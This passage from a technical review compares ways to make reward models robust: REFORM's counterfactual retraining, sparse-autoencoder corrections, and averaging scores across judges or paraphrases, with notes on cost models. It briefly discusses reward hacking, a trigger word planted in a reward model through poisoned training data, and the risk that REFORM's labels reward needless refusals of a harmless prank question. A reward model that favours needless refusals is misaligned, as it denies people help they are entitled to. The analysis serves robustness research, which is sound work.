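Crome's rewrites don't depend on the errors of the particular reward model being trained. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, developed REFORM, which uses a reward model's own scores to find answers that it misjudges. It works in five steps:

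1. Train a reward model on preference pairs in the usual way.
2. Select the 5% of training pairs that it ranks most confidently, since earlier work suggests that these have the most influence on training.
3. For each pair, generate a good answer with a low score and a bad answer with a high score.
4. Keep the new answers that reverse the correct order.
5. Add them to the training data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from the beginning.

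Step 3 builds an answer one token at a time. To find an underrated good answer, a language model trained to give good answers proposes several likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text with each of them added, and the program picks the token with the lowest value of

reward − α · log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text fluent. The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens. To find an overrated bad answer, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for answers with high rewards.

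In one printed example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original preferred answer suggests glitter (reward 3.23), and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter (0.73). The search produced a rambling refusal (−3.56). REFORM counts the refusal as a good answer that the reward model underrates, because it is harmless. But a person might find a rambling refusal to discuss a harmless prank no better than the answer suggesting cat litter. If the new training data contains many such cases, the reward model could learn to favour needless refusals. Gemini and GPT-4 checked whether generated answers were in the right class, but people didn't check the labels.

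Accuracy on clean text fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's preference data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could be chance. The models had to be trained from scratch, however. When the team instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new examples, its accuracy fell to about 52%, close to guessing.

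REFORM added only 10% to the number of training pairs, whereas RRM multiplied it by eight. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than RRM when the team made answers wordier, repeated harmful words, or misspelt or capitalised them, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. The model had already seen some similar changes, because some answers from the search contained misspellings and odd capitals.

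The test also perturbs only the preferred answer. In the printed example of added wordiness, a clear paragraph about the burka becomes one very long sentence, and its reward falls from 4.63 to −15.44. That fall is probably too large, but many readers would now prefer the other answer, so a judge that changes its ranking isn't necessarily wrong.

### Correcting scores without retraining

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a reward model's internal state to correct its scores, without changing its weights. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns this state into a list of numbers called features (16,384 in this study), most of them zero. Training encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable pattern in the text.

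The researchers compared two repairs. In feature steering, they find the 200 features that perturbations increase most, then reduce those features to almost nothing whenever the reward model scores an answer. In residual correction, they add a learned adjustment to the reward:

corrected reward = original reward + c(features)

The adjustment c is a weighted sum of the features. It is trained on perturbed pairs, where the better answer should score at least one point higher, and on clean pairs, where the adjustment should stay near zero.

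Residual correction usually worked better. The table gives its results on Anthropic's harmlessness data for two perturbations: paraphrasing, and adding a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. Because of how the researchers selected the pairs, accuracy before correction was 100% on clean pairs and 0% on perturbed ones.

| Reward model | Paraphrase: clean pairs still correct | Paraphrase: reversals repaired | Added phrases: clean pairs still correct | Added phrases: reversals repaired |
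|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 93.8% | 20.5% | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| Skywork 4B | 93.5% | 33.3% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B, version 2.0 | 85.2% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 100.0% |

For Beaver, the correction fixed 65.3% of the reversals caused by paraphrasing but spoiled 14.8% of the correct clean rankings. At these rates, it improves accuracy only if paraphrasing reverses more than about 18% of the preferences that were correct at first. The researchers' search for misleading paraphrases reversed 53%, so the correction would help against such an attack. Ordinary paraphrases may not reverse enough preferences to justify it.

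The near-perfect results for added phrases should be treated with caution because, in both training and testing, the warning always accompanied the better answer and the praise always accompanied the worse one. A correction could therefore succeed by raising the score of any answer with a warning, regardless of the rest of the text. Attaching the warning to the worse answer in half of the pairs would test for this.

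When the researchers tested new phrases in the same arrangement on Skywork 8B, much of the gain carried over, with the share of repaired reversals falling from 81.3% to 68.7%. When Claude instead of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, the share fell from 20.5% to 17.8%.

Another control casts doubt on the explanation for paraphrases. In a reward model trained on poisoned data, suppressing the 200 selected features repaired 35.4% of the reversals caused by paraphrases, but suppressing 200 random features repaired 34.8%. For reversals caused by a hidden trigger word, suppressing the selected features repaired 95.1%, compared with 14.1% for random features. A trigger seems to activate a small, distinct set of features, while a paraphrase changes many features slightly.

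Feature steering can also sharply reduce accuracy on other tests. After the researchers calibrated it on paraphrases, Skywork 4B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. Residual correction left Skywork's accuracy at 83.0% and raised Beaver's from 27.8% to 31.8%. Beaver's gain suggests that the correction improved its scoring of answer quality as well as its steadiness. Beaver had a lot of room to improve, because this helpfulness model had ranked only 53% of the original harmlessness pairs correctly.

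### Averaging judges or paraphrases

An evaluator can average scores without any new training, either by having several judges score the same answer or by having one judge score several paraphrases of it.

How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose k judges have equally large errors, with variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

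v · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

Averaging the scores of five judges with unrelated errors cuts the typical error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, five judges cut it by only 18%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 23%. Judges trained on the same preferences will tend to share errors, such as a bias towards long answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) similarly concludes that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning high rewards without better answers.

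A group of language models voting together came first in Frick and colleagues' test of human preferences, but it was less than one percentage point more accurate than GPT-4o alone. The test used clean text, so voting might help more with perturbed text.

Averaging scores over paraphrases addresses sensitivity to wording more directly. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and a judge scores A above B by 1.2, 0.8, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 on five paraphrases. The third paraphrase reverses the preference, but the mean gap of 0.6 still puts A first. If the judge instead favours B because B is longer, averaging may not help, since the judge may make the same mistake on every paraphrase.

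Averaging scores over five paraphrases takes five times as many scoring runs, and someone has to check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. The paraphrase penalty moves most of this work to training, but averaging leaves the judge unchanged, so the evaluator can still use its ordinary scores on clean text.

### What would change for a cost model

None of the four papers reports testing a cost model. The closest they come is REFORM's reward model for BeaverTails, which was trained on safety-related preferences but has no fixed zero.

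A paraphrase penalty would suit a cost model in one respect, because rewording an answer without changing its content shouldn't change how harmful it is. But the penalty could make scores consistent and still wrong. If a harmful answer has a cost of 0.4 and its paraphrase has a cost of −1.0, moving both to −0.3 removes the inconsistency, but the model then labels both versions safe. An evaluator would have to count missed harm and false alarms with and without the penalty, on both clean and perturbed text.

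Crome's neutral pairs would need a larger change to work for a cost model. Instructions for making a bomb and a recipe for bread are equally unhelpful replies to a question about passports, but they aren't equally harmful. Labeling them a tie would teach the cost model to ignore the danger. Its neutral pairs would have to contain answers people consider equally harmful, such as the same instructions in plain text and in a bulleted list.

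Averaging also needs care when the judges use different scales. If three cost models score an answer −1, −1 and +4, the mean is about +0.67, which counts as unsafe even though two of the three models rated the answer safe. A majority vote would label it safe. The evaluator has to choose between the two rules based on whether missed harm or a false alarm would be worse.
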